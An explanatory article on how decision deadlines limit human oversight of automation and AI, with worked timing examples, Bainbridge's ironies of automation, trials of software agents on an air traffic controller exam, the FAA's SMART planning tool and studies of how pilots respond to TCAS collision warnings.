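# Time-critical work and fast machines: where AI can stand in for human judgement, profession by profession

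## How much time a decision allows, and what a fast machine changes

Some decisions lose their value if they come late. An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging must speak to the pilots before the aircraft meet, while an insurance reviewer can usually leave a claim until the next morning. Both jobs now use automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines the term as a device or system independently doing what a human formerly did. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to tasks that used to need a person's reading or judgement, such as examining a tissue sample or assessing an insurance claim. The time a decision allows partly determines how far a machine can replace a person in such work, and whether a person can still correct the machine.

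A decision is time-critical when the time available is close to the time required, or less than it. The time available runs from the first sign that someone must decide to the last moment at which acting still helps. That moment comes before the harm, because actions take time to work. A driver, for example, has to brake well short of an obstacle. The time required is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus any delay in passing on the instruction. During take-off, the crew can stop on the runway only up to a certain speed, after which they have to fly. If an engine fails just before that speed, they have almost no time to choose.

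### Three tests of human oversight

The time test asks whether a person can intervene at all:

*time available > noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + transmission*

In an invented example, a tank will overflow 60 seconds after an alarm, and its valve takes 20 seconds to close, which leaves 40 seconds to start closing it. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 15 to work out which valve matters, 5 to decide and 5 to give the order, which takes another 5 to reach a colleague at the valve. The total is 35 seconds, leaving 5 to spare. An operator who has lost track of what the plant is doing may need 25 seconds instead of 15 to work out which valve matters, and then the tank overflows.

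Understanding the situation is the step in a decision that automation is most likely to lengthen. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who run a plant by hand may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information. Operators also vary, and a margin long enough for the average one will be too short for many others, so nuclear engineers treat success as a probability that rises with the minutes available.

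The volume test is about whether reviewers can keep up with the number of actions. If a machine takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, every hour of actions takes five hours to review, so the machine needs five full-time reviewers. Five is a minimum, because it assumes that the actions arrive evenly and that nobody pauses. If reviewers can spend only 80% of their time reviewing, the number rises to seven. A single reviewer could check only 120 of the 600 actions, or look at all of them for six seconds each. Having plenty of time for each decision does not solve the problem. A claims office with a week to answer each letter still falls behind if letters arrive faster than its staff can read them.

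The value test asks whether review is worth having. For an average decision, it pays when

*error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides*

A wrong override happens when a reviewer overrules the machine and the machine was right. In an example with invented numbers, a shop's software approves or refuses refunds and gets 2% of them wrong, at a loss of $500 each. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 per decision. The delay, including the reviewer's pay, costs $2 per decision. The reviewer also overturns a correct answer in 1% of decisions, which costs $300 each time, or an average of $3 per decision. Review therefore saves $6 and costs $5 per decision, so it is just worth it.

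Small changes reverse the result. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, review saves only $3 per decision, less than it costs. If the software stays the same but a tired reviewer catches 40% of the errors instead of 60%, review saves $4, which is also less than it costs. But if each error loses $50,000, review is worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.1%, because it saves $30 per decision. The test relies on averages, though, and requires a price for every loss, which is hard to defend when the loss is a life or a person's liberty.

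### Who or what sets the deadline

Physical processes set many of the tightest deadlines, as when an aircraft is falling or a reactor is overheating. Engineers can often design systems to allow more time, since a larger tank takes longer to overflow. Other deadlines come from an opponent or from other machines. An attacker leaves the defender as little time as possible, and a defender who speeds up gives the attacker a reason to do the same. The rest come from the organisation's own pace of work, such as a court calendar, a newspaper's closing time or a quota of claims per hour, and managers can change these. When an organisation reports that its staff have no time to check the machine, the organisation itself may have set that limit.

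Machine speed can make each of the tests harder to pass. A machine may act before a person can, as an automatic braking system does, and then even an attentive person fails the time test. It may produce more than a person can check, and then the person fails the volume test, although no single item is urgent. It may also force others to work faster. Once one trading firm's program responds to a price change faster than a person can read it, people at other firms have less time to respond, even though they have automated nothing.

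Reversibility means whether someone can undo an action, how fast, and with how much effort or expense. A missed deadline matters less when a person can easily undo what the machine did. The table compares twelve occupations. Its times are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements, and its last column covers the reversibility of the action, not of the harm the action is meant to prevent.

| Occupation and decision | Time available | Source of the deadline | Reversibility of the action |
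|---|---|---|---|
| Driver taking back an automated car | Seconds | Physical process | Partial; a swerve can cause its own crash |
| Airline pilot answering a collision warning | Seconds | Physical process | Quick and cheap once the other aircraft has passed |
| Air traffic controller separating aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Physical process | Quick, while spacing remains |
| Reactor operator responding to a fault | Seconds to hours | Physical process | A shutdown is reversible, at the price of lost output |
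| Emergency doctor treating a cardiac arrest | Seconds to minutes | Physical process | None for a shock already given |
| Pathologist reading a tissue slide | Minutes during surgery, otherwise days | Physical process or organisation | A corrected report helps only before treatment |
| Securities trader stopping an order | Fractions of a second to minutes | Other machines | Cheap before the trade, often costly after it |
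| Air defence crew approving a launch | Seconds to minutes | Opponent | Little or none after launch |
| Security analyst isolating a computer | Minutes to hours | Opponent | Quick, at the price of interrupted work |
| Software engineer accepting a code change | Hours to days | Organisation | Usually easy; not for deleted or leaked data |
| Insurance reviewer refusing a claim | Hours to weeks | Organisation | By appeal, though the patient may have missed care |
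| Judge ruling on a motion | Seconds in a hearing, weeks in writing | Organisation | By appeal, slowly; not for time spent in jail |

Several rows cover a very wide range, so individual decisions are a better unit of comparison than occupations. This is one reason standard job statistics help so little.

### What job surveys measure

O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has an item called "time pressure", but it doesn't record how much time workers have. It measures how often the job requires the worker to meet strict deadlines, which can be a month away, according to the question reproduced in Singulariki's *Time Pressure*, a page on a third-party site that republishes the data.

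The results look odd as a measure of urgency. According to O\*NET OnLine's *Air Traffic Controllers*, only 48% of US controllers report time pressure every day, although 96% make decisions every day and 76% call the consequences of an error extremely serious. O\*NET OnLine has the same items for three other occupations, in *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers*, *Physicians, Pathologists* and *Judges, Magistrate Judges, and Magistrates*. The figures for pilots and judges come from older releases of the database.

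| Occupation | Time pressure every day | Decisions every day | Errors extremely serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers | 48% | 96% | 76% |
| Airline pilots | 72% | 65% | 77% |
| Pathologists | 91% | 77% | 73% |
| Judges | 74% | 90% | 35% |

Pathologists, who can often take a second look at a slide, are almost twice as likely as controllers to report daily time pressure, and judges are more likely to report it than pilots. These answers may all be accurate. Pathologists have reports due every day, while a controller whose aircraft are well spaced may work a whole shift without facing what he or she would call a strict deadline. Each percentage also counts only the workers who reported daily pressure, so some of the other 52% of controllers may feel it every week.

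The full ranking shows the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, Singulariki lists freight forwarders at 4.95, journalists at 4.89 and embalmers at 4.74. Crossing guards and flaggers, who judge whether an approaching car will stop, score 2.21, among the lowest of 894 occupations. The item also barely separates jobs, since 844 of the 894 score 3 or higher.

Another O\*NET item is more relevant because it covers how far the speed of equipment determines the pace of work. 42% of airline pilots call this extremely important. The item identifies one source of the deadline but still doesn't measure how much time there is to decide. In a separate survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016) found that 16.2% of civilian jobs required a fast pace, 42.6% a moderate one and 2.5% a slow one, while the pace varied in the other 38.7%. Pace doesn't measure how long a decision can wait, since people can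 work fast on decisions that aren't urgent.

Even a better question would work poorly in a survey of whole occupations, because the tasks within an occupation allow such different amounts of time that an average would describe none of them. The controllers' task list includes both alerting emergency services and completing daily activity reports. Judges rule on evidence during a hearing and also write decisions on cases. The job description in O\*NET OnLine's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators* includes both recording data in logs and implementing emergency procedures. Usable figures have to come from accident reports, design rules and experiments that time one particular decision.

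### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations that want a person to supervise a machine mostly choose between two arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person responds too late, a machine with a human on the loop goes ahead, while one with a human in the loop does nothing, which is safe for a payment but may be fatal for a car approaching a wall.

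Neither arrangement gives a person real control if the time test fails. The remaining option is for an accountable person to decide earlier, by setting pre-authorised limits within which the machine may act without approval, such as a maximum order size for a trading program. That person then works without a countdown but has to foresee the situations in which the machine will act.

Reviewers miss errors even when they should have enough time to catch them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Another is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from receiving many warnings or approval requests, most of them needless. Both lower the share of errors caught in the value test. Experiments have also measured how time pressure changes people's reliance on AI advice.

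In the earlier example of 600 actions an hour, each of the five reviewers checks 120. If the machine makes one mistake in a thousand actions, each reviewer sees a mistake about once in eight hours, after approving roughly a thousand correct actions. With a more reliable machine, the mistakes are even further apart. Hiring more reviewers solves the volume problem but leaves each of them with even fewer mistakes to find.

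### Levels of automation

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are coarse labels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer designers a finer scheme for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. It separates four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different level within the same system. For example, a radar display may gather and sort everything automatically and still leave the whole choice to the controller.

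For the decision itself they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
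| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

Level 5 puts the human in the loop, and level 6 puts them on the loop. The time test matters most at level 6, because if the veto period is shorter than the time required, the system in practice works at level 7.

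Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For risky decisions, this tends to favour lower levels of automation, at which the computer suggests and the person chooses. But they considered a high level justifiable when the operator cannot respond soon enough, as with a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop into the core automatically.

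One weakness of the scale is that it has only one dimension, so more automation always counts as less human control. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because they release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, which lets the driver keep steering.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The levels describe how designers can divide the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had examined in 1983 how this division affects the person left with the remaining tasks. She wrote about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must still watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

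Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice, just when something has probably gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

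Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The FAA standard also cautions that passive monitoring may lengthen a person's response time in an emergency.

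Bainbridge also argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors more precisely. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is applying its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

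This argument is persuasive when checking a decision means making it again, but weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a person may need an hour to plan a route around a storm but a few seconds to see that a proposed route avoids it. For the harder cases, Bainbridge proposed that the computer use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This is difficult with current AI systems because their developers train them on examples and often cannot state the rule behind a particular answer.

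Automation can also shorten the time available for a decision. A controller that corrects for a slow leak keeps the readings normal, so operators see the first sign late, perhaps when the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual corrections and to "fail obviously".

The paper reviews other people's research and includes no new experiment. In some of the studies it cites, operators did not always leave decisions to the computer. In a study A. R. Ephrath presented in 1980, performance was worse with computer help because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. H. W. Sinaiko reported in 1972 that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is when help should have been most welcome.

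Bainbridge matched the remedy for an emergency to the speed of the failure. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. If the process can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, he can shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised water reactor, need a reliable automatic response whatever the expense. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can "buy time" with responses practised on a realistic simulator until almost automatic. Where an emergency calls for more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should take some of them. An aircraft in flight is harder because no one can switch it off, so the crew or the automation has to keep it flying while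 someone finds out what is wrong.

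## Air traffic controllers: one job with several deadlines

Air traffic controllers cannot stop the traffic while they think, because aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air. They avoid many emergencies by settling problems early. Flow planners match the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, sometimes months ahead. Closer to the time, a planning controller agrees with neighbouring controllers how each aircraft will enter and leave a block of airspace, called a sector. A tactical controller then talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. If two aircraft still head for each other, software triggers a short-term conflict alert, typically two minutes ahead according to *Solution space path planning* (2026), a study of route-planning software for controllers.

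| Layer | How far ahead | Who decides | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours to months | Traffic managers, with the airlines | Forecasts overloads, recommends routes and departure times |
| Sector planning | Tens of minutes | Planning controller | Predicts flight paths, points out possible conflicts |
| Tactical separation | Minutes | Tactical controller | The same, without suggesting what to do |
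| Conflict alert | About two minutes or less | Tactical controller | Warns |

One person may have to work in several of these layers at once. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the London Area Control Centre combines its 32 basic sectors into 5 to 15 larger ones, depending on traffic. One tactical controller normally manages each combined sector, often with a planning controller's support. Without that support, the tactical controller has to think both half a minute and half an hour ahead.

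### How distance becomes time

NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, teaches its trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) apart vertically. An aircraft may therefore fly directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

How quickly two aircraft close a gap of 5 nautical miles depends on their speeds and directions. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour) close at 900 knots, so they take 20 seconds. If their paths cross at right angles and both are due at the crossing point together, they close at about 636 knots and take 28 seconds. But an airliner flying at 450 knots behind one at 420 gains only half a nautical mile per minute, so it takes ten minutes. Controllers also see the traffic with a small delay, because the radar data in London arrive about every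 six seconds. In that time, the head-on pair gets 1.5 nautical miles closer.

A two-minute alert allows more time. In the head-on case, it comes when the aircraft are 30 nautical miles apart, 100 seconds before they breach the 5-mile minimum. If the controller wants one of them to climb 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, the climb takes 30 seconds, so it has to start within 70 seconds of the alert. If giving the instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it takes 10 seconds, and the aircraft needs another 10 to begin climbing, the controller has 50 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and decide. An attentive controller can do that, but one who is dealing with a different pair of aircraft may not. The alert can also come much later if an aircraft turns unexpectedly.

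Margins are smaller close to an airport. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary timeline, the tower controller told the helicopter crew about the jet just under two minutes before the collision. The crew said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the crew whether they could see the jet, and a conflict alert is audible in the background of that transmission. Three seconds later, the controller told them to pass behind it. The crew may not have heard the whole instruction, because someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the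 controller was speaking. The crew repeated that they had the jet in sight, and the aircraft collided about 15 seconds later.

The controller responded before the collision, but the instruction, the crew's understanding of it and the turn all had to fit into 17 seconds. Most of the useful time had passed after the first exchange. Once the controller had approved separation by eye, safety depended on whether the crew were looking at the right aircraft, which a radar display cannot show.

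### Instructions that need no follow-up

NATS instructors teach trainees not to depend on a last-minute instruction. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ensuring" separation, meaning that the aircraft should stay far enough apart even if the controller says nothing more.

Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards 35,000 feet and another will cross its path at 33,000 feet. The controller could clear the first aircraft all the way up, expecting it to be well above the second by the time they cross. If it climbs more slowly than expected, the controller has to notice and step in. It is safer to clear it only to 32,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb once the two have passed. Then, even if the radio fails or the controller is busy elsewhere, the aircraft levels off 1,000 feet below the other one and stays there.

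The second instruction still has a deadline, but missing it now wastes fuel or leaves the aircraft at the wrong height at the handover to the next sector, without causing a loss of separation. In effect, the controller has made the dangerous decision earlier, when there was plenty of time. The flight is less efficient as a result, and the controller often has to make one more call on a radio frequency that all the pilots in the sector share.

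Airspace designers can do some of this work in advance. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Mallard, a software agent for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and each aircraft stays within 1 nautical mile of its own, so aircraft in neighbouring lanes remain at least 5 nautical miles apart without intervention. That leaves mostly heights and the spacing along each lane to manage. If a large storm forced aircraft out of the lanes, Mallard would not be suitable as it stands, and control would return to people or other tools.

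### Software agents take the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested software agents on tactical control. Carvell and colleagues argue that more than fifty years of research has automated little of controllers' decision-making, partly because academics simplified the job to suit their methods. They instead gave the agents a version of the exam that NATS gives its trainees.

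Trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, set in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade the trainees on six competencies. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator and held workshops with controllers and instructors over a year to decide what a machine should have to do. They kept four competencies: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). They left out communication and "human factors", such as how a trainee copes with mistakes. The agents therefore sent their instructions to the simulator as data instead of speaking to a pilot.

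An agent could practise on the training exercises as often as its developers liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden. Each exam had three thirty-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded every competency on a four-point scale. A separate assessor read all three reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

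The researchers also checked whether instructors agree about what good controlling is. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour scenarios, some run by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. This is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree about a single run, which is a good reason to have an assessor judge three.

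Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon treats the task as an optimisation problem, repeatedly adjusting each aircraft's planned path and looking for a set of paths that is safe and efficient. Hawk took the exam again in August after its developers revised its rules.

| Agent and exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
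|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Hawk improved because its developers learned from the written reports what to change. In January the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, including one where the error was large enough to affect two other sectors. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed exit height. They also made Hawk look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its designers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement. It did worse than Hawk on controlling because its highly optimised paths didn't resemble the orderly techniques that instructors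 teach.

The safety grades are surprising because the assessor recorded no loss of separation in any of Falcon's exercises and, according to the comments on Hawk, it also maintained separation throughout. A test that only counted breaches of the 5-mile and 1,000-foot minima would have shown no failures. But Falcon had repeatedly failed to *ensure* separation, and the assessor found six such failures by Hawk, plus one instruction that was unsafe in itself. Separation had depended on the agent continuing to give the right instructions at the right time, and on pilots and wind behaving as expected.

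Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to passing, which is true if one counts competencies but less convincing given that the rest of the course builds on safety and that this is an early exam for trainees still far from controlling real traffic. However, keeping aircraft separated is a rule that programmers can test for. Before Mallard accepts a plan, it simulates what would happen if the wind changed, pilots responded late, or radio contact failed for 15 minutes. Controllers who reviewed its reasoning in trial scenarios found it broadly familiar, and Mallard has resolved conflicts in a few simplified exercises. Kent and colleagues had not yet given it the full exam.

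### When the machine is too slow

Planning for a whole sector can take a computer longer than the traffic allows. In the first Bluebird trials, the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with an exam in real time. Richard Cannon, a researcher at NATS, describes the result in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers. The agent responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power, not the agent's method, and intended to make the code run faster.

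Comparing plans is the slow step. The Bluebird simulator runs a single London sector about 50 times faster than real time, so an hour of traffic takes 72 seconds. That is fast enough to examine one plan but not hundreds. Mallard, for example, simulates the whole sector again after every change, because moving one aircraft out of the way may put it in front of another. It tries up to three changes in a row, so with five options at each step it needs at most 156 simulations: one for the original plan, then 5, 25 and 125. Even at one second each, these would take more than two and a half minutes, longer than controllers typically have after a conflict alert.

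In practice the search should usually be much shorter, since Mallard stops at the first safe plan and most conflicts have a simple solution. If it finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller. As Bainbridge warned, people would then receive the cases the machine could not solve, but the aircraft would already be moving apart when the alert arrived.

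A machine's speed can also be useless when pilots get their instructions by radio. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, often make a stream of tiny corrections to an aircraft's heading and speed. A pilot cannot follow dozens of spoken corrections, so researchers have developed a way to combine them into single instructions. Human controllers already give fewer, larger instructions.

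The project's next aims include a live shadow trial of a sector, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes as the world's first. In a shadow trial, an agent works on current traffic but its instructions do not reach the aircraft. This is a safe way to test how the agent interprets real situations, but a weaker test of control, because the pilots still follow the human controller. Once the agent decides to turn an aircraft that the human leaves alone, the traffic on its screen no longer shows the consequences of its own decisions.

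### AI enters at the slow end

Outside the simulator, air traffic control uses AI for flow planning. On 21 September 2026 the FAA began limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the rollout began at three major airports and is part of an $875 million software overhaul.

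The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June. The agency's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two connected products the contract covers. The first is a new data system for the national command centre, where managers balance the number of flights against capacity. The second, SMART, is an enhancement within that system. It uses the system's data to predict where demand will exceed capacity and to propose other routes and departure times before the aircraft leave.

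The "conflicts" that SMART looks for are therefore mostly plans that don't fit together, such as more arrivals than a runway can take in an hour, rather than aircraft on a collision course. The FAA expects to find some of them days, weeks or months ahead, and Daleo, in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, gives the furthest horizon as six months. A forecast made that far ahead can show an overfull schedule but not a particular thunderstorm, so SMART also keeps updating its forecasts during the day.

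According to the FAA's two-page fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, FAA staff must review SMART's recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, supported the idea on that basis in April. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said in a statement quoted in *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo in September*. He added that controllers had lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins.

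Staff have hours or days for the review, so it easily passes the time test. It is less certain to pass the volume test, because a system that revises its recommendations all day could produce more than the staff can examine, and they might then approve most of them without reading them.

The case for SMART is that airlines and the FAA often work from different data, so a clash between plans may not become apparent until the aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, says its staff knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts a day that end up causing delays. The controllers' information is also spread over many screens and spreadsheets. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promises fewer delays, less stress for controllers and lower fares.

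Critics told NPR that the software would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that Don Beyer, a member of Congress from Virginia, was also sceptical, though a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries. The critics have a point, because better schedules don't change how a controller separates two aircraft. It is hard to see how SMART could have prevented the Potomac collision, for instance, since the conflict between a landing jet and a military helicopter arose within a couple of minutes.

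But schedules do affect how busy a controller is. A controller with 18 aircraft in a sector can give each one an average of 3.3 seconds of attention per minute, compared with 5 seconds when there are 12. If SMART prevents such peaks, it gives controllers more time without interfering in their decisions, which seems a better safety argument for it than the promises about fares.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use software from the same company. It gathers weather, wind and traffic data in one place, and the dispatcher compares options and chooses a route, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). This is some evidence that the approach works for daily planning at one airline. The FAA's task is harder because it must divide limited capacity among competing airlines.

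### Are the most urgent tasks automated first?

Air traffic control is only partly automated where people are too slow. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, software already performs two in the most urgent layer, where the conflict alert works. It gathers information and analyses it. Newer tools extend this. By September 2026 the FAA had installed a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground at 100 of a planned 220 airports, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026). But the controller decides what to do about a conflict, and Carvell and colleagues know of no operational system that makes such decisions for controllers. The nearest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that uses rules of thumb rather than recent AI methods.

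Machine recommendations about which action to take, by contrast, are arriving first where people have hours to consider them. The consequences of a mistake explain this better than urgency does. If SMART recommends a bad departure time, someone can reject it, and if nobody does, the passengers are late. If an agent turns an aircraft into the path of another, the controller may have 20 seconds to notice and undo it. A short deadline makes a fast machine more attractive but leaves little chance to correct it, so its developers have to prove beforehand that it is safe. Pepper and colleagues call approval of such agents for live traffic a significant long-term challenge, and expect the simulator to be useful sooner, for example in training controllers.

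Urgent decisions are easier to hand over to a machine when there are few options. A tactical controller can change an aircraft's heading, height or speed, and has to consider every other aircraft in the sector. In the last seconds before a possible collision, the choice is little more than whether to climb or descend, and a machine on board the aircraft gives the pilots that instruction.

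## Pilots: collision warnings and assumed reaction times

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer that follows fixed rules and works independently of controllers and their radar. Work on such devices began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. After another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress made TCAS compulsory on larger airliners. In most cockpits, TCAS tells the pilots what to do but cannot move the aircraft itself, so its designers had to assume how quickly pilots would follow its instructions.

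### How TCAS counts down

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From the replies it also works out how far away each aircraft is and how quickly the gap is closing. It then estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

*tau = distance ÷ closing speed*

Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at 900 knots have a tau of 48 seconds. If one is overtaking the other and closing at 90 knots, the same 12 miles give a tau of eight minutes. The formula fails for aircraft that converge very slowly, because they can drift dangerously close while tau is still long. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, whatever the closing speed.

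The FAA's booklet on TCAS II, the type that airliners carry, sets out the sequence. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet it runs as follows:

1. At 48 seconds, the pilots get a traffic advisory. They hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but may not leave their assigned altitude on this basis alone.
2. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also too close in height, TCAS projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended. It picks a direction, preferably one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical separation.
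3. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both units pick the same direction at once, the one with the higher transponder address switches.
4. The pilots carry out this resolution advisory. TCAS keeps recalculating and may strengthen, weaken or reverse it.

The calculation in the second step assumes that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute soon afterwards. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the advisory, the assumed delay is only 2.5 seconds.

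A pilot in level flight who starts to climb five seconds into a 35-second advisory gains about 710 feet by the closest approach. One who starts after 15 seconds gains about 460 feet, since each second of delay reduces the gain by 25 feet. The TCAS target at cruising altitude is at least 600 feet, so the later climb falls about 140 feet short.

Pilots have less time closer to the ground. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, the resolution advisory comes at 15 seconds. TCAS issues none below about 1,000 feet, partly because an instruction to descend could put the aircraft into the ground. The jet over the Potomac was only a few hundred feet up, so TCAS could not have told its crew how to escape.

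Kuchar and Drumm (2007) explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS only advises pilots because it has no information about storms, high ground, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. The pilots still make the decision, and they have a few seconds to weigh its advice against what else they know.

### How pilots respond

Ground radar stations can record the advisories, so researchers can compare them with what the aircraft did. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded 1,725 advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. When TCAS called for a climb, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as its designers had assumed. Another 63% went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the wrong way. Some of the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they could ignore the advice, which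 is common in the US, where controllers often let pilots keep apart by eye.

A larger European study, *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), covered over nine million flight hours. It reported that eight seconds after the advisory, only 38% of crews were following it and 34% were flying in the opposite direction. But this measure was too strict, because a pilot who reacts after exactly five seconds needs another three to reach the required rate of climb or descent from level flight, and longer if the aircraft was climbing when the advisory to descend came.

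The same researchers later allowed for this in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), where the share following rises to 55% and the share going the wrong way falls to 1%. The table gives the revised results at eight seconds.

| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
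| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

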